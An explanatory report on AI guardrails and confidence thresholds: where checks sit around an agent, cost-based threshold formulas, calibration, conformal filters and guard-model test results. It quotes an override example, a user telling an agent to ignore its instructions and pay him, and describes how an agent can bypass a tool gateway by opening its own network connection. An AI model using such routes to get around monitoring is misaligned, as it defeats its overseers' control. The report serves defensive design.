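# Guardrails and confidence thresholds in AI systems, and how they fail

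## What are guardrails and confidence thresholds?

A guardrail is a check around an AI model that can block, alter, delay or hand over the model's inputs, outputs or planned actions. A confidence threshold is the score at which such a check, or the system itself, switches from one response to another, for example from allowing a message to blocking it. Companies use both with large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and with agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things like search a database, send an email or pay out money.

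People use the word "guardrail" loosely. Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, count company policies, cleaned training data, fine-tuning and encryption as guardrails. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes human oversight, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) includes the training that shapes a model's behaviour. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, use the word more narrowly, to mean only the filters around a system that stop certain outputs. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) expresses roughly that idea in symbols. A model M turns a prompt x into an output y, a guardrail G acts on y before the user sees it, and a policy function π gives each output a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject).

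In this report, "guardrail" has a meaning close to the narrow one, but it covers inputs and actions as well as outputs. It excludes training, so a model that declines a request because of how it was trained has not hit a guardrail. The wide sense may be adequate for a policy document, but it makes the question "do guardrails work?" nearly impossible to answer, because encryption and refusal training fail in quite different ways.

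### Where a check can sit

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, write to customers and pay refunds. It can pay up to 50 dollars without approval. A customer, Dana, writes that her 40-dollar kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The process can be stopped at five points between her message and the payment.

One is the incoming message. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* has a diagram of a similar system, in which a user tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send him $1,000. Two small language models check his message, one for irrelevant requests and the other for unsafe ones. The message also goes through a moderation service and fixed rules such as length limits and banned terms. The agent can call the refund function only if the message passes. Models that developers train or instruct to judge whether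 content or an action breaks a policy are called guard models. The input also includes more than the text the customer typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so the photo that Dana attaches would count too.

The agent's own model then reads the message and may refuse. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they can add standing instructions, such as "never refund more than the order total", to the system prompt, which the model reads before every conversation. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, call such instructions "soft constraints" because a manipulative message can override them and a model update can change how reliably the model follows them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page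 about an earlier 2026 model, similarly distinguishes the model's training to refuse clearly malicious requests from the separate classifiers that monitor traffic.

If the agent writes back to Dana, a check can read the outgoing text. A wrong reply can cost a company money even if the agent does nothing else. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held it liable and ordered it to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes an output check as the last enforcement point before a reply reaches the user, with lists of permitted and prohibited behaviour. Such a check can catch a bad reply even after an attack has worked on the agent, but it might not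 have caught Air Canada's. Burt and colleagues point out that plausible but wrong advice contains no banned words and looks normal to a filter. To catch the error, the check would have needed to compare the reply with the real fare policy.

Paying Dana requires a tool call, which is a structured request with an order number and an amount. A check can sit between that request and the payment system. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) distinguishes this boundary from the one between model and user, and a check can judge different things there. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine. Llama Guard, a well-known guard model, will give a verdict that depends on the text around the command, but what matters is that nobody can undo the deletion. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change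 anything, whether the change is reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Looking up the kettle order would rate low, and paying Dana would rate higher.

Hard limits on what the agent can reach come last. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* observes that telling an agent to respect a spending limit does little if the payment system lets it spend more. In Saboo and Dong's demonstration, any code the agent writes runs in a sealed environment with no network connection, and the database rejects changes that lack a valid cryptographic signature. A payment system that refuses a 60-dollar refund is a guardrail in the sense used here, but never giving the agent the password to the shop's bank account is plain access control, because it leaves no action to judge.

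All of these checks cover only what passes through them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight places to put the controls. A gateway in front of the refund tool reads each refund request in full, but an agent can bypass it by opening its own network connection. By the paper's analysis, five of the routes bypass every placement above the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system. A control in the kernel can monitor nearly everything the agent's processes do, but not the content, so it would record a connection but not that the connection carried a refund. Most of these findings were derived rather than tested, since the test workload used only four of the 15 routes.

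### What a check can do

The simplest response is to allow the request and pay Dana her 40 dollars. The system can also allow it with a warning, say by paying her and flagging the order for the accounts team, or it can block the request. When the doubt is about facts, the easiest option is often to ask for more information, such as a clearer photo in Dana's case.

Escalation means handing the decision to a person, and coverage is the share of cases the system settles without one. OpenAI names two main triggers for escalation: the agent has failed too many times (it still cannot work out what Dana wants), or the action is high-risk, such as a large refund. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the agent proposes a tool call, the software records a request for approval instead of carrying it out, and the saved run resumes once somebody approves or rejects the call. For cybersecurity work,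 the same page recommends failing closed, which means that an action does not go ahead if the review times out. Under the same rule, Dana would have to wait.

The remaining response is to fall back to a weaker model, which makes more sense for requests involving dangerous knowledge than for operating appliances such as kettles. When Anthropic's classifiers flag certain virology or toxicology requests sent to Claude Opus 5.5, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. If the user has turned this fallback off, the conversation pauses. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked without a fallback.

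### Rules and scores

Software can enforce the rule "never refund more than 50 dollars" by comparing the refund amount with a fixed limit, whatever reason the customer gives. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) concludes that runtime guardrails matter most where the system can observe the event, the rule is precise, and the intervention has to come before the harm. The refund limit meets these conditions, but "treat customers fairly" is not precise enough.

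The shop can't look up whether Dana's claim is honest, but a model can estimate how likely it is to be fraudulent. That estimate is a confidence score. Suppose the model gives her claim a 0.30 chance of being fraudulent. The shop then needs a threshold, perhaps 0.50, above which a claim goes to a person. Unlike the 50-dollar limit, which applies to a fact about the payment, this threshold applies to an estimate that may be wrong. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the judgement is right, so that about 30 of every 100 claims scored at 0.30 turn out to be fraudulent.

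Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for filters on its Gemini models, describes a threshold that developers can adjust. The filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and a developer can block only "high", or "medium" and up, or "low" and up. According to Krantz and Jonker, lower thresholds catch more but may flag safe content, while higher ones may let risks through. Google's filter measures probability, not severity. In the documentation's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might think the slashing worse. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the default method on Google's enterprise platform also measures severity and blocks content if either score reaches the chosen level. The same setting, "block medium and above", can therefore block different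 content in two Google products.

Rules can also be wrong. In Saboo and Dong's demonstration, the code is meant to stop refunds above $149 on a $149 order, but it only checks whether the database command contains the characters "149.00". A refund of $10,149.00 would pass because it contains them. A partial refund of $120.00 doesn't, so the code would block it for exceeding the order limit. This is teaching code, and a real payment system would compare the numbers, but people can still make mistakes when they turn a written rule into a test.

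### Two kinds of error

A check's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks or flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests and runs a fraud check on each. The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) puts fraud at 9% of all retail returns, so assume 90 of the requests are fraudulent. This table uses invented figures for the check's performance.

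| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Honest | 91 | 819 | 910 |
| Total | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 91 out of 910, or 10%. More than half of the flagged customers, 91 of 163, are honest, because honest customers are so much more common. If only 1% of requests were fraudulent, the same check would flag about 107 people, 99 of them honest. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the check gives the right verdict on 891 requests out of 1,000, while a shop that paid everyone would be right on 910. The check may still be worth having, depending on how much harm a fraudulent refund does compared with insulting an honest customer. Choosing a threshold involves the same comparison.

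A guard that blocks everything misses no violations, and one that passes everything raises no false alarms, but a guard can't always avoid both errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, if a model can produce any finite string of text, a guard free of both errors exists only when an algorithm can determine, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy. This is possible for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on false statements in the idealised form they study. The theorem does not estimate how often errors occur, and Amer and colleagues state that it does not show guardrails to be ineffective. They are more hopeful about actions, because a monitor that observes every action and can stop each one can enforce a ban on a specified set of actions exactly. Covering every action is difficult, however, given that Toyoda and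 colleagues found ways around most controls.

### Reliability and legitimacy

Everything in the table concerns whether the system can be relied on to get the refund right. Whether the system is entitled to pay it is a separate question.

Suppose a second customer, Omar, has returned a 400-dollar coffee machine. The warehouse has scanned it in, the dates fit, and the agent is 98% sure that the refund is due. It still has no authority to pay, because the shop's limit is 50 dollars, and better evidence wouldn't change that even if it made the agent 99.9% sure. The agent lacks authorisation, which is permission from someone entitled to give it that covers this action, its target and its extent. In Dana's case, the agent has authorisation because her 40-dollar refund is within the limit, but it is unsure whether the refund is due because her photo is blurred and it can't tell a crack from a reflection.

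A shop that relied on a single 95% confidence threshold would reasonably hold Dana's refund but would pay Omar's without permission. Sending both cases to a manager would be safer, but she would have a different job in each, giving permission for Omar's refund and judging a photograph for Dana's.

Practical advice often treats an agent's reliability and its permission to act as one question. OpenAI recommends human oversight of sensitive or irreversible actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", which suggests that an agent can eventually earn permission to act through a good record. One could answer that a good record gives the manager a reason to raise the limit, but the old limit applies until she does. The same guide also asks for authorisation controls alongside guardrails, so OpenAI has not overlooked the distinction. People disagree about how far permission can be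 separated from reliability.

*Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, argues that the central issue is what a company has made its chatbot available "to say, receive, promise, and do", not simply whether its error rate is low enough. It also warns that a chatbot's lack of authority doesn't settle whether the company has an obligation, since a customer may reasonably have relied on what the chatbot told her.

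Authority alone does not make an action legitimate either. Toyoda and colleagues cite several reported attacks in which an agent did harm while staying within its authority. Legitimacy is the broader question of whether an action may be taken at all, given authority, justification and context, however likely it is to succeed. ITWeb points out that many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss. A hundred payments of 40 dollars to the same account would each fall within the shop's limit, but together they would cost it 4,000 dollars that nobody had agreed to spend.

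## How is a threshold chosen?

If someone can put numbers on the burden of a review and the harm of a mistake, simple algebra gives the score at which a system should stop acting alone. The reasoning comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading smudged print as a statistical decision problem, in which the machine should minimise expected risk under weights that somebody has already given to the consequences of each decision. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for rejecting a character, that is, declining to classify it, and relates the rejection rate to the error rate.

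### When a person can check

Let a review cost c_r, a wrong decision c_e and a right decision nothing, and let p be the probability that the system's decision is right. Acting then costs (1 − p) × c_e on average, while a review costs c_r every time. Acting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when (1 − p) × c_e is at most c_r, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − c_r/c_e.

Suppose a manager's review of a claim costs the shop 2 dollars and a wrong decision costs 40, the price of Dana's kettle. The threshold is then 1 − 2/40, or 0.95. If the agent paid a claim with a 0.30 chance of being fraudulent, it would cost the shop 12 dollars on average, more than the review, so the claim should go to the manager.

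DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost for an AI agent whose probabilities are accurate. If an agent overstates its chance of being right by five percentage points, its real threshold is 0.90 instead of 0.95, and it will act in cases it should have escalated.

The threshold rises with the cost of a wrong payment. A wrong payment on Omar's 400-dollar coffee machine would cost ten times as much, so the threshold for his refund is 1 − 2/400, or 0.995. The agent's 98% confidence is below that, so his claim would go to the manager even if the shop had no 50-dollar limit.

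At a threshold of 0.95, each decision the agent takes alone has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, and most have less, so the overall error rate on those decisions should be below 5%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, credit Chow with the general result that, if the probabilities are fully known, the error rate can't exceed the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

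The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the manager gets 3% of her cases wrong, a review costs on average 2 dollars plus 3% of 40, or 3.20 dollars, and the threshold falls to 0.92. The agent should therefore decide more cases by itself when reviewers make more mistakes.

For a yes-or-no question, the rule produces two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c for the cost of a rejection (here, asking the manager) relative to the cost of an error. In Dana's case, c is 0.05. If both kinds of error cost the same, the agent should pay when the probability of fraud is below 0.05, refuse when it is above 0.95, and ask the manager in between. It doesn't need to distinguish 0.96 from 0.99, because it refuses either way. If a review costs at least half as much as an error, the middle band disappears, because one of the two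 answers always has at least an even chance of being right.

### When nobody can check

A filter that reads millions of messages often has no reviewer behind it and must either block a message or let it through. Let p now stand for the probability that a message is harmful. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × c_f on average, where c_f is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through costs p × c_m, where c_m is the cost of a miss. Blocking is at least as cheap when

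p ≥ c_f/(c_f + c_m).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, and the filter should block a message even if it is 99% likely to be harmless. Baggage screening makes a similar trade, with many harmless bags searched to avoid missing a dangerous one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50.

One can also use the formula in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad each kind of error is assumed to be relative to the other. A developer who leaves a filter at 0.50 because it looks neutral is in effect treating blocking an innocent user as exactly as bad as letting a harmful message through. That is an odd assumption for most uses, and quite possibly one that nobody involved holds.

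### The ROC curve

Both formulas need scores that work as probabilities, and many scores don't work that way. A developer can instead run the check on cases whose true answers are known, try every threshold and count the errors. Plotting the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Lowering the threshold moves the check up and to the right along the curve. A worthless score gives a straight diagonal, so catching 30% of the harmful cases means flagging 30% of the harmless ones. A good score bends the curve towards the corner where the check catches every harmful case and flags no harmless ones. Changing the threshold only selects a point on the curve, so improving the curve itself requires a better model.

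Here are three points on an invented curve for the shop's fraud check, with 90 fraudulent and 910 honest claims. The middle row is the check from the earlier table. A missed fraud costs 40 dollars in every row.

| Threshold | Frauds caught (of 90) | Honest customers flagged (of 910) | Total cost if a false alarm costs $10 | Total cost if a false alarm costs $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 36 | 9 | $2,250 | $2,520 |
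| 0.20 | 72 | 91 | $1,630 | $4,360 |
| 0.03 | 86 | 318 | $3,340 | $12,880 |

When a false alarm costs 10 dollars, the cheapest threshold in the table is 0.20, which matches the formula's result of 10/(10 + 40) = 0.20. At 40 dollars per false alarm, the cheapest threshold is 0.50.

The ROC curve can also supply the two cut-offs of Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that picks a point on the curve for each cut-off by minimising the total cost. In theory, the method is equivalent to Chow's rule for suitably general costs. But Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and the paper cites studies in which the ROC method did better on real data.

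### What prevalence does

The ROC curve itself leaves out how common harm is. Write π for the prevalence, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The average cost per case is then

π × m × c_m + (1 − π) × f × c_f.

When π is small, the second term dominates. At the shop where only 1% of claims are fraudulent, the operating point in the middle row of the table produces 99 false alarms and 2 missed frauds per 1,000 claims. If a false alarm costs 10 dollars, these errors cost 1,070 dollars, while having no check at all would cost 400. The same operating point worked well at the other shop, with the same model and the same costs per error. The score is also no longer accurate as a probability, because by Bayes' rule a claim that should score 0.20 at the first shop should score only about 0.025 at the second.

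The numbers are more lopsided for a filter that looks for rare and serious harm. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, a million messages contain 100 harmful ones. A filter that misses 5% of harmful messages and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, which is good by most standards, would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag about 4,000 harmless messages. Only about 2.3% of its alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, the filter could flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless messages.

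The filter can still be useful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the 95 catches justify up to 9,405 false alarms, more than twice the number it raises. But a user who trips the filter is almost certainly innocent. At 2.3%, the company might reasonably show the user a notice, but it shouldn't close the account.

Tests can hide this effect because test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured email filters on a test set in which about half of the messages were phishing or spam. With BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, 99.2% of the flagged messages were unwanted. When they recalculated for an inbox with 2% phishing, the figure fell to 70.7% at the same threshold. They also consider a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing.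 With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the team has to read about 500 legitimate emails a day. A rate of 1.5% raises that to about 750, and reading the extra 250 could take one person a whole working day.

### Fixing the error rate instead

Often nobody can put a number on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car's autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. Their alternative is selective prediction, in which a model answers only some cases and the developer looks at the error rate among those cases (risk) and the share of all cases the model answers (coverage).

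Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and error. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe two ways to choose a point on that trade-off without deciding how bad a rejection is. A developer can fix the highest acceptable error and then maximise coverage, which suits a medical test. Or she can fix the coverage and minimise the error, which suits a shop whose manager has time for only 50 claims a day. Chow had already proposed something similar in 1957, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, as an alternative to minimising expected risk.

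Requiring zero errors is rarely practical. A system can always meet that requirement by answering nothing, and sometimes it has no other way to guarantee it. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that even with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, any method that guarantees zero error has to reject everything for some distributions of cases. This is true even when a perfect boundary exists.

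Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches for a threshold that meets a target error rate. It uses a trained image classifier and a set of labelled images not used in training, sorted by the classifier's confidence. It tries a threshold and counts the mistakes among the images above it. Because a low count could be luck, it then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If this upper limit is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to keep more images. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. With 5,000 images, the search takes 13 tries.

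They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was right about 93.5% of the time. For a target of 5% error, the network answered 96.0% of the test images and got 4.9% of those wrong. For a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% and got 0.9% of those wrong. Lowering the target from 5% to 1% therefore increased the share of images handed over from 4% to 21%. On the much harder ImageNet collection, they could guarantee 2% error while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The guarantee holds with 99.9% probability over the draw of the labelled images. The networks date from 2017, but the procedure should carry over to newer models because it needs only a score that tends to rank right answers above wrong ones.

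### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction also sets a threshold from held-out cases, and the version suited to a filter needs only harmless ones. A developer collects 1,000 known harmless cases and has the model score them. The filter then flags a new case only if its score is above the 10th highest of the 1,000.

Adding one new harmless case brings the total to 1,001. If it is the same sort of case as the rest, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The filter flags it only if it ranks in the top 10, so the probability of a flag is at most 10/1,001, just under 1%. The probability can be lower if there are ties, because the filter doesn't flag a new case that only equals the 10th highest score. This limit holds even if the scores are not probabilities and even if the model is poor.

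Bista and colleagues express the same rule as a p-value. For a new case with score s and n harmless cases in the pile,

p = (1 + number of harmless cases scoring s or more)/(n + 1),

and the filter flags the case if p is at most the target, α. This p is not the probability that the case is harmless. A p of 0.005 means that only about 1 harmless case in 200 would score so high. The general recipe in *SAFER* (2025) puts the cut at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest score. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.01 that is the 991st lowest, which is the 10th highest. The recipe also shows how many cases a developer needs. With fewer than 99 harmless examples there is no such position, and a filter that promises 1% can't flag anything.

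Bista and colleagues tried this on about 40,000 emails from public collections, setting aside 2,000 legitimate ones for the pile and aiming for 1% false alarms. They compared it with the usual practice of tuning a threshold on a validation set, a labelled sample not used for training. Besides BERT, they used two general-purpose models that are now old, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and asked each for the probability that an email was phishing.

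| Model | False alarms, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Caught, tuned | Caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept the false-alarm rate under 1% for all three models, but with GPT-4o it let through almost half of the unwanted mail because the scores were too coarse. GPT-4o gave only 10 different scores across the whole collection and Claude 11, compared with 1,176 for BERT. A threshold has to flag every email with a given score or none of them, so GPT-4o had no setting with a false-alarm rate between 1.5% and 0.1%. Two standard ways of recalibrating scores didn't help either general-purpose model, because they change the existing values without adding new ones. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness produced 105 values,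 and the filter then caught 73.2% of unwanted mail at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Bista and colleagues conclude that they would reject single-run GPT-4o, which seems right.

They also say that the method doesn't make a model better at telling phishing from ordinary mail. Anyone who already knew which emails were phishing could have picked the same threshold by hand. The method lets a developer choose a defensible threshold before the real traffic arrives, but it guarantees nothing about how many phishing emails the model will miss or whether false alarms will fall evenly on different groups of people.

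The 1% is also an average over all the piles of harmless cases that the developer might have collected, and she has only one. When Bista and colleagues drew piles of 100 emails for BERT, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some piles gave a threshold whose false-alarm rate was well above the target. With piles of 1,000, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points, and they recommend piles of at least that size.

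### When new cases stop resembling the old

The ranking argument assumes that if the new case were shuffled in with the old ones, nobody could tell from the scores which was new. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires a slightly stronger assumption, that all the cases are independent draws from one source.

This can fail in many ways in a running system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists situations the training data never covered, inputs built to mislead the model, outliers from causes such as a broken sensor, and drift, which is gradual change in the data. The shop might meet all of these in one December, when gift returns arrive from people who never bought anything and a fraud ring starts using generated photographs of cracked kettles.

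Bista and colleagues measured what happens when the source of legitimate mail changes. They set BERT's threshold with emails from the energy company Enron and tested it on legitimate mail from SpamAssassin, a spam-filtering project. The false-alarm rate was 2.1%, twice the target. GPT-4o reached 1.7% with the sources swapped, while Claude stayed under 1% in both directions. If ε measures how far the new distribution of harmless mail lies from the old (the total variation distance), the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, but nobody knows ε when the mail changes. A change of model or prompt also invalidates the old threshold, and the developer has to score a new set of emails.

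The guarantee of a 1% false-alarm rate covers only harmless emails, so it still holds when an attacker rewords a phishing email until it scores low enough to get through. The attacker could break the guarantee only by tampering with the emails used to set the threshold or with the legitimate traffic.

Raising the threshold does little to catch unfamiliar cases, because a model can be wrong about them with high confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model can't separate the classes, from novelty, where the case is unlike the training data. A novelty check can pass unfamiliar cases to a person before the model scores them. In the shop, it would send the first few generated photographs to the manager, even if the model would have given them high confidence scores.

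Researchers have begun to apply conformal bounds to the text that models write, where the filter has to judge a reply while it is still being generated. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the safety risk of the output for given control settings, and also finds settings that would keep the risk within a chosen limit. Like the email thresholds, these bounds assume exchangeability, and a limit on average risk can still allow a high risk for a particular kind of harmful message. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) attempts a stricter guarantee, a proof that every point in a region of harmful inputs lies above the guard's threshold. The researchers trained three guard models to detect toxic text, and in every region they defined, the check found a point that the guard would let through.

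### Whose costs?

All of these methods depend on someone's judgement of how bad each outcome would be. Chow's weights were "preassigned", and a developer who fixes the error rate at 1% makes the same judgement but expresses it as a rate.

Who makes that judgement matters a good deal, because the people who choose a threshold usually bear only some of the losses it causes. In the shop's table, 10 dollars might be what the shop loses when it flags an honest customer who then buys her next kettle elsewhere. It leaves out the customer's loss, perhaps an afternoon on the phone and a month without her 40 dollars. Either of two thresholds can be mathematically correct, depending on whose losses the shop counts. If it counts only its own, it should choose 0.20 and flag 91 honest people. If it also counts the customer's and the total is 40 dollars, it should choose 0.50 and flag 9.

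The email figures involve a similar transfer. In an inbox of 10,000 messages with 2% phishing, Claude's conformal threshold would spare the security team about 314 false alarms and let through about 13 more phishing emails, if the measured rates carry over. The change is worthwhile if a missed email does less than about 25 times as much harm as a needless review. Bista and colleagues chose to control false alarms because they think needless reviews cause the most trouble in practice. That is probably true for the analysts who read the flagged mail, but an employee who opens one of the 13 additional phishing emails might consider it well over 25 times as harmful as a needless review.

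## Does a model's confidence match how often it is right?

The cost formulas for choosing a threshold work only if a score of 0.95 means that the system is right about 95 times in 100. Calibration error measures how far the scores are from that. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts decisions into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of decisions that were right, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

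ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of decisions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose the shop's agent decides 100 refund claims, with these invented results.

| Average score | Claims | Decided rightly | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The agent is overconfident, since its scores are too high in both bins.

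A score can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If 9% of claims are fraudulent, an agent that gives every claim a 0.91 chance of being honest has no calibration error, but its scores don't separate honest claims from fraudulent ones. For a threshold to work, right decisions must also tend to score higher than wrong ones.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a guard model has to answer "safe" or "unsafe", a developer can read the probabilities of those two words and rescale them to add up to 1. If the probabilities are 0.72 for "unsafe" and 0.08 for "safe", the score for "unsafe" is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.90.

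Some companies hide these probabilities. A developer can then ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement is a coarse measure. With five answers to a yes-or-no question, for example, the majority's share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the three kinds of score in a test of language models as content moderators. Token probabilities were best at separating wrong answers from right ones for all six general-purpose models, and agreement between five answers was usually worst. The numbers the models stated were better calibrated than token probabilities for all six. Google's Gemma-2-9B, for example, had a calibration error of 16.8 points with token probabilities and 10.5 with stated numbers. A company that only wants to pick out the doubtful cases should therefore use token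 probabilities if it can get them, but it has to correct them before putting them into a cost formula.

### What bias does to a threshold

At the shop, a review costs 2 dollars and a wrong decision costs 40, so the correct cut-off is 0.95. Suppose the agent's scores are all 0.10 too high. A claim that scores 0.95 then has only a 0.85 chance of being decided correctly. Acting on it without a review costs 0.15 × 40 = 6 dollars on average, 4 dollars more than a review, even though the software applies the rule correctly.

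The shop can't correct for this bias by raising the cut-off to 1.05, because scores can't exceed 1. Every claim with a true chance of 0.90 or more gets a score of 1, so the shop can no longer separate the claims it should pay from those it should review. If the scores were instead 0.10 too low, no claim could reach 0.95 and the manager would have to review all of them.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

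Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public collections of prompts and replies in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Researchers usually consider an error over 10% poor. Several of the guards, including two versions of Llama Guard, gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

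Calibration was worse for prompts written to get past a model's restrictions. WildGuard still classified these prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are right.) But its calibration error was 34.9%. The error also depended on which model had written the reply. Llama Guard 2 had a calibration error of 5.8% on replies from the model Qwen and 39.4% on replies from the model Zephyr. A company that replaces its chatbot's model may therefore need to recheck its guard's scores, even if the guard hasn't changed.

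One experiment suggests that some of the errors occur because guards judge the prompt even when asked to judge the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a blank space, which is harmless, and asked the guards to judge it. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 62.9% chance of being safe after a harmless prompt but only 16.4% after a harmful one.

### Ten moderators on the same items

Hu's test, from September 2026, compares general-purpose models with guard models. It uses about 1,400 items, about 200 from each of seven publicly available safety benchmarks, and roughly half of the items are harmful. They include adversarial prompts, insults in dialogues, statements about minorities and descriptions of immoral acts. Each model must either flag an item or leave it alone. The table shows the results for the six general-purpose models. Its last two columns give the error rate if the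 model decides every item, and if a person decides the half it is least confident about.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
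| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including someone's account of coming out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

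OLMo also had almost the lowest calibration error, so a company that chose its moderator by that number alone could have picked the one that missed the most. Averaging obscures a large difference between harmless and harmful items. OLMo's error was 6 points on harmless items and 31 on harmful ones, while Llama's was 73 and 3.

The four guard models in the test were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis. Hu left the moral judgements out of this comparison because the guards weren't built for them. On the remaining items, the guards were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models and flagged less harmless content (4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33%). But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50% of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. WildGuard missed 11%, although some of its training data overlapped with one of the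 benchmarks.

### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence. It converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a temperature, T, and converts the result back to a score. A developer picks the T that makes the true answers most probable on a labelled sample. Any T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.50. Hu's best T for Gemma was about 6.2. Dividing by it reduces the log-odds of a 0.99 score from 4.6 to 0.74, which converts back to a score of 0.68.

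Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, measured the calibration error on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Gemma's went from 16.9% to 3.7%, and Llama's from 36.8% to 11.8%, which is still poor.

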